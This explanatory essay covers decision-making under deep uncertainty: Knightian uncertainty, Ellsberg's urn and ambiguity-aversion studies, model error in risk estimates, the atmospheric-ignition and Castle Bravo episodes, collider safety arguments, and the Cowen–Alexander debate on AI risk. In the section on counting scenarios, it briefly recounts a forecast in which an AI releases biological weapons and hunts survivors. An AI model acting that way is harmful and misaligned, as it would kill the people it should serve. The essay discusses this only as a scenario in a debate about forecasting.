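# Deep uncertainty and trust in decisions about transformative technologies

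## What deep uncertainty is, and why people answer it with trust

Deep uncertainty arises when people have to make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. Analysts often apply the idea to long-range problems such as climate and water supply, but it also fits transformative technologies, which could change a whole economy or society for better or worse. With nuclear weapons, particle colliders, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, governments, laboratories or regulators have had to decide whether to build, release, slow or stop something before anyone could reliably say what it would do. Because calculation can guide such decisions only so far, people rely heavily on trust in those who appear to know more.

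### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two things that everyday speech calls "risk". He kept that word for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either from calculation, as with dice, or from past records. A fire insurer covering ten thousand houses cannot tell which will burn next year, but it can predict fairly well how many will, so pooling them turns unknown losses into a steady cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations that cannot be pooled this way, generally because each is too unlike any other to be grouped with it.

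John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made much the same distinction. In his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. On such matters, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". War began two and a half years later, but that does not show that anyone could have estimated its probability well in 1937.

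Both men wrote mainly about missing probabilities, but other things can be missing too. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, defined deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put on the quantities in that model, and the value of the outcomes. For example, two people may expect the same harvest from a genetically modified crop and still disagree about whether the world is better with it, and more field trials will not settle that disagreement.

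Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the usual decision table, which has a row for each available action, a column for each way the world might turn out, and in each cell the consequence of that action in that world. Under risk, people agree on the probability of each column. In the mildest kind of uncertainty, only the probabilities are missing. Under deep uncertainty, people may be unable to draw the table because they dispute which columns belong in it, what goes in the cells, or whether a given consequence is a gain or a loss. Helgeson counts the regulation of new technologies among the cases where this happens.

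### Ellsberg's urn

One school of thought rejects the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, held that a person's degrees of belief show in the bets they will accept. Savage proved that if someone's bets obey a few rules of consistency, an observer can work out probabilities from them, even for events with no statistics behind them. If people generally followed those rules, all uncertainty could be treated as risk. Even if a minister insisted that nobody could put a number on some danger, an observer could work out the minister's own number by offering bets.

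In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that conflicts with this scheme. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Someone draws one ball at random, and the player wins either $100 or nothing. The player chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

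| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each choice looks sensible alone, but no set of probabilities fits both. If the player's probabilities of red, black and yellow are *r*, *b* and *y*, preferring bet I to bet II requires *r* > *b*. Preferring bet IV to bet III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r* and contradicts the first inequality. How much the player values $100 makes no difference, because every bet offers the same prize.

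The player knows the odds in bets I and IV. The other two bets involve what Ellsberg called ambiguity, which concerns the quality of a person's information about the odds (how much there is, how reliable it is, whether the sources agree) rather than the odds themselves. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the question to colleagues and other acquaintances. He was impressed by how many of them kept to their answers after he had pointed out the conflict with Savage's rules. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg last asked. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the rules. Answers to the urn question are therefore good evidence that reasonable people do not always act as though they had probabilities in mind, but they do not settle whether people ought to.

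### How common ambiguity aversion is

In later experiments, the preference was less common than the fame of the example would suggest. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, gathered 40 experimental studies and found that the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with an average of 56.6%. Some of these subjects may only have been breaking a tie. A person who guesses that black and yellow are equally common has no reason to favour either bet, and may simply take the one with known odds. In the studies that checked for a strict preference, the average was 51.2%.

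Their own experiment addressed another possibility, that subjects avoid the unknown colours because they think the experimenter has rigged the urn. Students hammered nails into a board, and rubber balls bouncing down through the nails later determined the mix of colours, so not even the experimenters could know it in advance. About 40% of the subjects were ambiguity averse, roughly the same proportion as in a control test where rigging was possible. About a quarter bet on the unknown odds instead.

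The preference also depends on whether people face gains or losses, and on how likely the outcomes are. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017) reproduced the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but with losses or less likely events the subjects were mostly indifferent to ambiguity or sought it out. *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found aversion everywhere for gains, but much weaker aversion for losses. The outcomes of technology that cause the most worry are losses, and often ones that people think unlikely. Laboratory stakes are small, so the comparison is loose, but these results give no reason to assume that a public or a cabinet will instinctively lean towards caution.

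People also differ a great deal in how they respond to unknown probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money across three possible events. As in Ellsberg's urn, one event had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. The subjects' choices were about as consistent with expected-utility theory (choosing as though they weighed the value of each outcome by its probability) as those of people who did the same task knowing every probability. On average the subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity, but a model that allowed for attitudes to ambiguity fit better for 42.9% of them, and a model with one fixed set of probabilities fit better for 44.8%.

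The original Ellsberg choices may not reflect a dislike of ambiguity, at least as economists usually model it. In the experiment in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), subjects were just as likely to make a similar choice that the classical models of ambiguity aversion cannot explain, so something else may explain both choices.

### Why new technologies are a harder case

A new technology is more uncertain than Ellsberg's urn. The player knows the colours, the prize and the number of red balls, and could empty the urn afterwards and count. Ellsberg listed the results of research and development among the events likely to seem ambiguous, and a transformative technology adds several difficulties of its own.

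A decision to release a transformative technology happens once, or a handful of times under changing conditions, so there are few similar cases to pool. Knight doubted that an intelligent person would treat any single choice as wholly isolated, since errors in different decisions tend to partly cancel out. He made an exception for a choice that stakes a whole fortune or a life. It seems fair to extend that exception to a technology whose failure could ruin a society, because there may be no later decisions that could make up for the loss.

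The effects of a technology depend on what rivals, users, criminals and legislators do once it exists, and some of them will be responding to the decision itself, whereas balls in an urn do not change colour when someone bets on them. Lempert and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the long term that the people who live in a future will shape it by their own decisions. An engineer could therefore understand a device completely and still be unable to forecast its effects on the world.

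The people who understand a new technology best tend to be the ones building it, and they often stand to gain money, status or the chance to finish their work. Critics can also have reputations that depend on their warnings. An interest in the outcome doesn't prove that someone is wrong, and may even sharpen their judgement. Knight remarked that modern economies rest on the theory that people predict better when they bear the results themselves, though he allowed some doubt about the facts. The theory fits a manufacturer who will lose money on a bad product better than it fits a developer who would collect most of the gains while strangers bore the worst of the losses.

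### What people do when they do not know

One response to deep uncertainty is to make an estimate anyway. Keynes thought the need to act leads practical people to overlook their ignorance and behave as though they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. A rough estimate can still be useful because it exposes assumptions to criticism. The danger is that people later forget how little evidence supported it.

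Others choose the option whose worst outcome they could most easily bear. Most people betting on Ellsberg's urn do something similar when they choose bets whose odds can't be lower than they seem. Decision theorists have turned both habits into formal rules.

Many people do neither and look for someone who seems to know. Knight regarded this as one of the basic ways a society handles uncertainty. He called it "specialization", meaning selecting particular people to bear uncertainty for the rest, and saw the entrepreneur as a leading example. People who do this replace a question about the world ("how likely is this to go wrong?") with a question about people ("who can tell me, and should I believe them?"). That can feel like progress, because everyone has a lifetime of practice judging other people.

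But relying on a person who seems to know does not remove the uncertainty, and an expert who gains trust by sounding certain risks losing it at the first surprise. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) warns that predictions made under deep uncertainty, where experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, can often undermine trust.

### Reliance, trust, confidence and faith

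Everyday speech blurs several attitudes, including reliance and trust. Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that they will perform, with no view of their motives. An engineer relies on a pressure valve, and a regulator may rely on a company to report its accidents because the fine for not reporting them is large. Trust also involves choosing to make oneself vulnerable to another's conduct, expecting them to act well. A regulator who drops inspections because the company's managers seem conscientious is trusting them.

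In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person makes a choice. People have confidence when they expect something without considering an alternative, as when they go for a walk without considering that a car might leave the road and hit them. They trust when they choose a particular babysitter or used car, knowing that the choice may turn out badly. If they are disappointed, people who had confidence blame something outside themselves, while people who trusted regret their own decision. Luhmann adds that trust is needed only when the possible damage exceeds the advantage sought, since otherwise ordinary calculation would be enough.

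Luhmann suggests that elections turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters on the winning side, and that trust becomes mere confidence again when people conclude that voting changes nothing. Officials who choose to license a transformative technology, or investors who choose to fund it, are in a position to trust its developers. Most of the people it will affect never had such a choice, so it is often inaccurate to say that the public trusts a laboratory. The public may have confidence in the laboratory or lack it, but if something goes wrong, most people will have no decision of their own to regret.

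Faith is a commitment to act on a claim without waiting for, or looking for, further evidence. People have faith in a claim but trust a person or an institution, so they can have one without the other. An official may trust a scientist and still ask to see new data every month. An investor may have faith that a machine will end poverty while trusting none of the firms that build it. The term "faith" is neutral here, because some decisions have to be made before the evidence is available.

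### Two conclusions that people draw from uncertainty

People usually invoke deep uncertainty to support one of two claims. One is that decision-makers should act cautiously, because nobody can rule out a terrible outcome. The other is that nobody should firmly believe that any dramatic future will happen, whether catastrophe or abundance, because so little supports forecasts of that kind.

A person can support caution on a grand scale, such as halting a technology, and also doubt dramatic forecasts, but the doubt weakens the case for the caution. Such caution needs some reason to take a dramatic outcome seriously. Doubt need not remove that reason, since people sensibly take precautions against disasters that they think improbable. Nor does doubt favour going ahead, because the benefits that developers promise are a dramatic forecast too. The case for caution and the case for doubt need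 separate arguments, since either could be right while the other is wrong.

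## Find out how much is unknown, and whether the risk estimate can be relied on

The case for caution and the case for doubt both start from ignorance, so anyone weighing them needs to know what is unknown. In 1945, physicists could calculate roughly how a nuclear fireball would lose its energy, but nobody had measured how readily the nitrogen in the air would fuse inside one. Calling the bomb's effects "uncertain" would have hidden that difference. A decision-maker can make such differences clear by sorting everything relevant to the decision into four lists before accepting anyone's estimate of the risk.

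| List | What belongs on it | What to write beside each item |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Things that people have measured, or that follow from well-tested theory | Who measured it, and under what conditions |
| Bounded | Quantities that nobody knows, but that evidence keeps within limits | The limit, and the assumptions behind it |
| Disputed | Questions on which competent people give different answers | What finding would change either side's mind |
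| Unmodelled | Effects that nobody has worked out | Whether they could change the decision |

The last list is the hardest to fill in, because it covers things nobody has thought of. It helps to ask both the people who made each calculation and specialists in neighbouring fields what it leaves out.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a similar method for people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system. The decision-maker records what they do not understand and whether it matters, and someone checks that the simplifications in the safety argument are true enough for the decision. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and it led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They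 have not yet tried out their tests of a decision-maker's understanding, so it is too early to say whether the method would catch someone who only seems to understand.

### The chance that the estimate rests on a mistake

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the chance of that is probably much greater than one in a billion. Model error here means the possibility of such a mistake, whether it lies in the model, the theory or the arithmetic.

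Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening.

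- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and about 99.9% of it comes from the second line. The total would still be one in a million if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. More work on the report's figure would therefore barely change the total, but having a second team check the argument might change it a lot.

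To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. In a prediction of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model is a set of bodies with their positions and masses, and the calculation is the arithmetic done on that model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old contained a mistake in the theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

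To estimate a rough overall error rate, they used retractions of scientific papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, they used hospital records, in which 1 to 2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, and chose one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

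These figures come from research far removed from the physics of catastrophes. Most serious mistakes never lead to a withdrawal, which suggests that the true error rate is higher. On the other hand, some withdrawals are for misconduct, and a safety report on the end of the world should get more checking than an ordinary paper. The figures make it hard to believe that any single complicated argument has less than a one in a million chance of being wrong, but they don't show whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

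The most serious objection is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate. A sensible starting point is the probability the decision-maker would have assigned to X without hearing the argument, since a bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger. That probability would be practically zero for dropping a pencil, because nobody can suggest how doing so might destroy the world, and refusing to drop it seems just as likely to. It could be much higher for a machine that creates conditions nobody has studied. The formula does not provide this probability, but it shows that anyone relying on a tiny risk estimate needs to estimate it.

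When a report gives a moderate estimate of risk, a flaw in its argument could just as well mean that the danger is smaller as that it is larger. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. If the argument gives 10%, a small chance of error hardly matters in either direction. *Probing the Improbable* therefore has less bearing on AI. Forecasters disagree widely about the probability of an AI disaster, but as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

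### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

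According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, then took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not catch fire. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of this happening was very low. But when the project exploded its first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had yet measured how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse.

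In 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most the reaction could give. They did not know how often nuclei would fuse, so they based the rate on the physical size of the nucleus, a generous assumption. The air would lose energy because hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through air and escape instead of heating more nitrogen.

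They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. The fire dies out when this ratio is above one, and they found that it was above one at every temperature, though not always by a wide margin. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who notes that the ratio fell to about 1.6 at one temperature, though that was tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind could make the air.

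Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler version of the argument. A bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. Stars contain the same elements, and even at their centres the relevant reactions take millions or billions of years. He offered this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depended on theory.

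Physicists knew how electrical repulsion keeps nuclei apart, and they could put an upper limit on the fusion rate without having measured it. Of the four lists, the unmodelled one included some less simple kind of burning, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed might sustain itself. They asked for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Other physicists later checked the calculation. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo it from first principles, and they reached essentially the same answer. In the 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. A fresh derivation and a direct measurement both reduce the chance of a hidden mistake, but they came years after the Trinity test.

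### Where "three in a million" comes from

The best-known number in this story, three in a million, first appeared in 1959 in a magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Three in a million was therefore his limit for going ahead, but later writers reported it as an estimate of the risk.

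When Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations. The surviving method supports Bethe's rejection of the number, since it compares energy gained and lost to produce a safety factor, and nothing in it would turn that factor into three in a million. The number has also changed in the retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, about a ninth of what Buck printed.

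Bethe's confidence grew with time. Time reported that he told a Senate committee, after his work on the bomb, that ignition seemed only "extremely unlikely". Later measurements justified some of the change, but Wellerstein suspects that by the time of the interview Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the concern in 1945. Even "simply impossible" assumes that the physics is right, so it is a claim about P(X|A). Bethe had good reasons to think the physics was right, and a decision-maker in 1945 would have needed to hear them.

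### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT), though other accounts put it between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

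Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly counted on the lighter one, lithium-6, but left out the reaction of lithium-7. When Bates and Chadwick ran the problem through modern computer codes at Los Alamos, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory obtained similar results with different codes. Ord and colleagues rely on the usual explanation when they use the test as an example of a model that was too narrow.

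The old story, that the designers forgot the key lithium-7 reaction, was believable because they did have poor data, since the reaction's estimated likelihood rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick think the true cause may never be fully understood, and can only speculate that it may have been a mistaken account of how materials behave under extreme pressure. The test is a clear case of model error whichever explanation is right. The new account is less comforting, because a careful reviewer might have spotted a forgotten reaction, but specialists still do not know what a reviewer should have looked for.

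Planners made a separate mistake about fallout. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, explains that many of them believed an earlier hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had produced very little. It had produced a lot, but the wind had carried it over open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. These planners treated the amount of fallout as known when nobody had measured it. Wellerstein concludes that the radiological disaster was avoidable even with the uncertainty about yield and weather.

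Physicists from the same laboratory were right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere but wrong about the yield of the Bravo test, partly because predicting a yield required more precision. They could rule out ignition by showing that energy losses exceeded gains, even when they exaggerated the gains to be safe, whereas to predict a yield they had to get every important quantity nearly right. A decision-maker can usually put more trust in a bound built on pessimistic assumptions than in a best estimate. Even so, Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction, a larger error than the atmospheric calculation's narrowest safety factor of 1.6 would have covered. The conclusion about the atmosphere was secure because that factor already included pessimistic assumptions and applied at a temperature that no bomb could reach.

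### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Critics have feared three kinds of disaster from particle colliders, which drive beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. The collisions might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards at the speed of light. They might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or they might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues review the safety arguments for two colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN.

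The basic defence of collider safety is the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with far more energy than a collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and the stars we see should have been destroyed long ago. The argument is attractive when the theory of strangelets or black holes is in dispute, because it does not require that theory to be correct.

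However, a cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through without interacting. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay behind. Physicists assessing the safety of RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made this way would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up in newly forming stars and cause explosions that astronomers would see. From the observed number of such explosions, the physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk they calculated.

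The argument from the Earth's survival did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Even if planets were regularly destroyed, the remaining observers would all find that their own had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the rate at which planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster had much time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

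This is evidence, as Ord and colleagues say, that experts can overlook an important flaw. But correcting the argument lowered the upper limit on the risk, so the machine still appeared safe. The episode gives some reason to think that P(not A) is not tiny, but it doesn't suggest that P(X|not A) is large.

Most of the concern about the LHC involved black holes. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano defended the collider's safety with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed.

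1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would be slowed down by the matter it passed through, so the Earth's survival would count as evidence again.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also consume these stars, which astronomers observe to be far older than that would allow.

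The evidence from dead stars fills the gap left by the difference in speed. It also helps with the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom identified, because people on Earth would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs kept disappearing. This reasoning doesn't work for a collapse of empty space, which would arrive at the speed of light and leave nobody to observe it.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they didn't give a probability. If each of the three stages of their argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The stages are not fully independent, because the same two people assembled them and the last two both depend on observations of cosmic rays. Even so, the combination is much stronger than any one stage.

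Ord and colleagues were not satisfied, and calculated how low the risk would have to be. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it unwise to assume so low a value without further argument, and called for more analysis before the LHC went ahead.

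Their method is useful because it shows exactly which belief the decision depends on, but their verdict is less convincing. The defence fails only if all three stages fail, and even then the collider would have to produce a stable, fast-growing black hole for there to be a disaster. It seems reasonable to put the chance of that well below 0.15%, though someone should have written down and defended that judgement.

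### Two ways of misstating what people know

A common failure is to give a figure more precise than the evidence supports. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC at a conference in Oxford. That may be a fair statement of what follows from accepted physics, but it can't be a fair statement of the risk, because no human argument is that reliable. The same problem affects any estimate smaller than the likely rate of mistakes in the reasoning behind it. An estimate is also suspect when nobody can produce the calculation, as with Compton's three in a million. The remedy is to ask for the working, and then for a separate estimate of how likely the working is to be wrong.

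The other failure is to claim ignorance only when it is convenient. A developer may insist that nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a new AI system, then give a confident figure for the economic growth it will bring. A campaigner may treat the unknown effects of releasing a technology as a reason for alarm, but assume that the effects of doing without it are well understood. Readers can detect this failure by checking whether the standard of proof changes with the conclusion.

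Ord and colleagues note that people who build a model with a desired answer in mind tend to reach it, whether they hope to show safety or danger. This need not be dishonest. They recommend having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. Where the promised benefits are as speculative as the harms, it makes sense to add a third team to argue that the benefits will not arrive.

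## Judge a forecast of a dramatic future

Physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. No single calculation can settle a forecast that artificial intelligence will end poverty, or kill everyone, within a few decades, because the outcome depends on what people will invent, buy, fight over and forbid. Some people conclude, largely correctly, that nobody should be confident in any dramatic future, good or bad. But people can easily mistake this uncertainty for a reason to think that things will probably be fine.

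### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a well-known version of this view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He was answering people who see a high risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will destroy humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Cowen's argument has five steps.

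1. Nobody at the beginning of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of the changes it would bring. People can predict the near-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting what comes later.
2. AI is a radical technology, so the correct attitude is "radical agnosticism". Every specific scenario is unlikely, and extinction is only one of many distant possibilities.
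3. The longer people argue about AI, the gloomier they become, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a changed society would hang together.
4. Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical technological change. That period is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
5. Since upheaval is coming, people should at least get something for it. AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity, so "we should take the plunge".

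The first two steps don't support the last. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. That is a forecast about the long-run effects of a radical technology, and his first step was that nobody is good at making such forecasts. He may be relying on history, since he thinks anyone replaying the past would accept the printing press despite the wars of religion that followed it. But if past technologies are evidence about AI, other people can cite less encouraging examples.

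The fourth step is true of most periods, and it leaves most questions open, just as a tenant who has to leave a flat can still choose when to go and where. Cowen accepts part of this, since he supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend) and has funded some of it.

### Which past cases count

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he examined three possible versions. The first is that hardly anything ever threatens to wipe out humanity, so people should assume that AI won't either unless there is strong evidence that it will.

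That is an appeal to a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and Alexander points out that AI belongs to more than one. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has arisen from one of humanity's ancestors about a dozen times, and by his account it wiped out the older species every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Anyone who uses either figure has to explain why its reference class is the right one.

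Both classes are weaker evidence than they look. If every major invention had a 3% chance of killing everyone, we would still have about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred of them (0.97^100). The record therefore makes a high risk per invention unlikely, but it fits easily with a risk of 1% or 2%, which most people would find alarming. The sample is also biased because nobody can look back on an invention that killed everyone, which is the same reasoning Tegmark and Bostrom applied to the survival of the Earth.

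Nobody has established that the newer species exterminated its ancestor each time, since climate or interbreeding may explain some of the disappearances. No ancestor designed its successor, tested it or had a way to switch it off. The 100% figure also depends on leaving out chimpanzees, which are less intelligent than humans and still exist.

People can judge a comparison between AI and past cases by asking what produced the outcome in those cases and whether the same causes would apply to AI. Alexander takes the term "reference class tennis" from the online forum LessWrong, whose members go too far when they say that the only winning move is not to play. Humanity survived its inventions largely because people kept control of them and the damage was usually local or slow enough to correct. The two sides dispute whether people would keep control of a very capable AI, so the record of inventions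 can't settle whether AI would cause human extinction. The record is more useful for narrower questions, such as how long a new machine takes to spread through an economy.

### Counting scenarios

The second reading of Cowen's argument is that the future could go a hundred ways and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to study us, trade with us, convert us or kill us, and a clever person could add dozens more possibilities. Each addition would lower the calculated chance of an attack, even though nobody had learned anything about the aliens.

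The trick also works in reverse. Someone could list 99 ways for AI to kill everyone, put all the futures in which people survive under one heading, and arrive at a 99% chance of extinction. The calculation assumes the scenarios are equally likely, but they rarely are, because some cover far more possible futures than others.

Cowen is right that any detailed scenario is improbable. One example is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Events will almost certainly not match those details. But AI could kill everyone or create abundance in many different ways. The probability of each outcome is the sum over all the ways it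 could happen, so it can be much larger than the probability of any one scenario.

People who fear AI sometimes make the counting mistake too. They argue that most of the goals an AI could have would be bad for humans, so a trained AI will probably have a bad one. The blogger segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, discusses creationists who calculate the odds of all the information in a living thing appearing at once, ignoring the gradual selection that produced it. Training isn't a random draw from all possible goals either, so this argument for danger fails, but training may still produce bad goals.

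### No evidence, and the 50% rule

The third reading is that nobody has proved AI will be catastrophic, so people should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this with the early weeks of the covid pandemic, when doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. Many people took this to mean that it did not.

Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found something had it been there. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and a test finds nothing. The chance of danger falls to about 1% if the test catches nine in ten dangerous systems, but only to about 9% if it catches one in ten. Similarly, the fact that no AI has yet killed everyone is weak evidence of safety if no AI so far could have done so.

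Alexander also proposes that people who are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. He says anyone who gives a different figure must be using some information and should say what it is.

This fails as a general rule. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give 50% to "this bloxor is red", 50% to "it is blue" and 50% to "it is green", which add up to 150%. Giving each colour a third avoids the contradiction, but then the answer depends on how many colours are listed, which was Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios. Nobody is totally ignorant about human extinction, either. Alexander's estimate at the time was 33%, so he was relying on something other than the rule.

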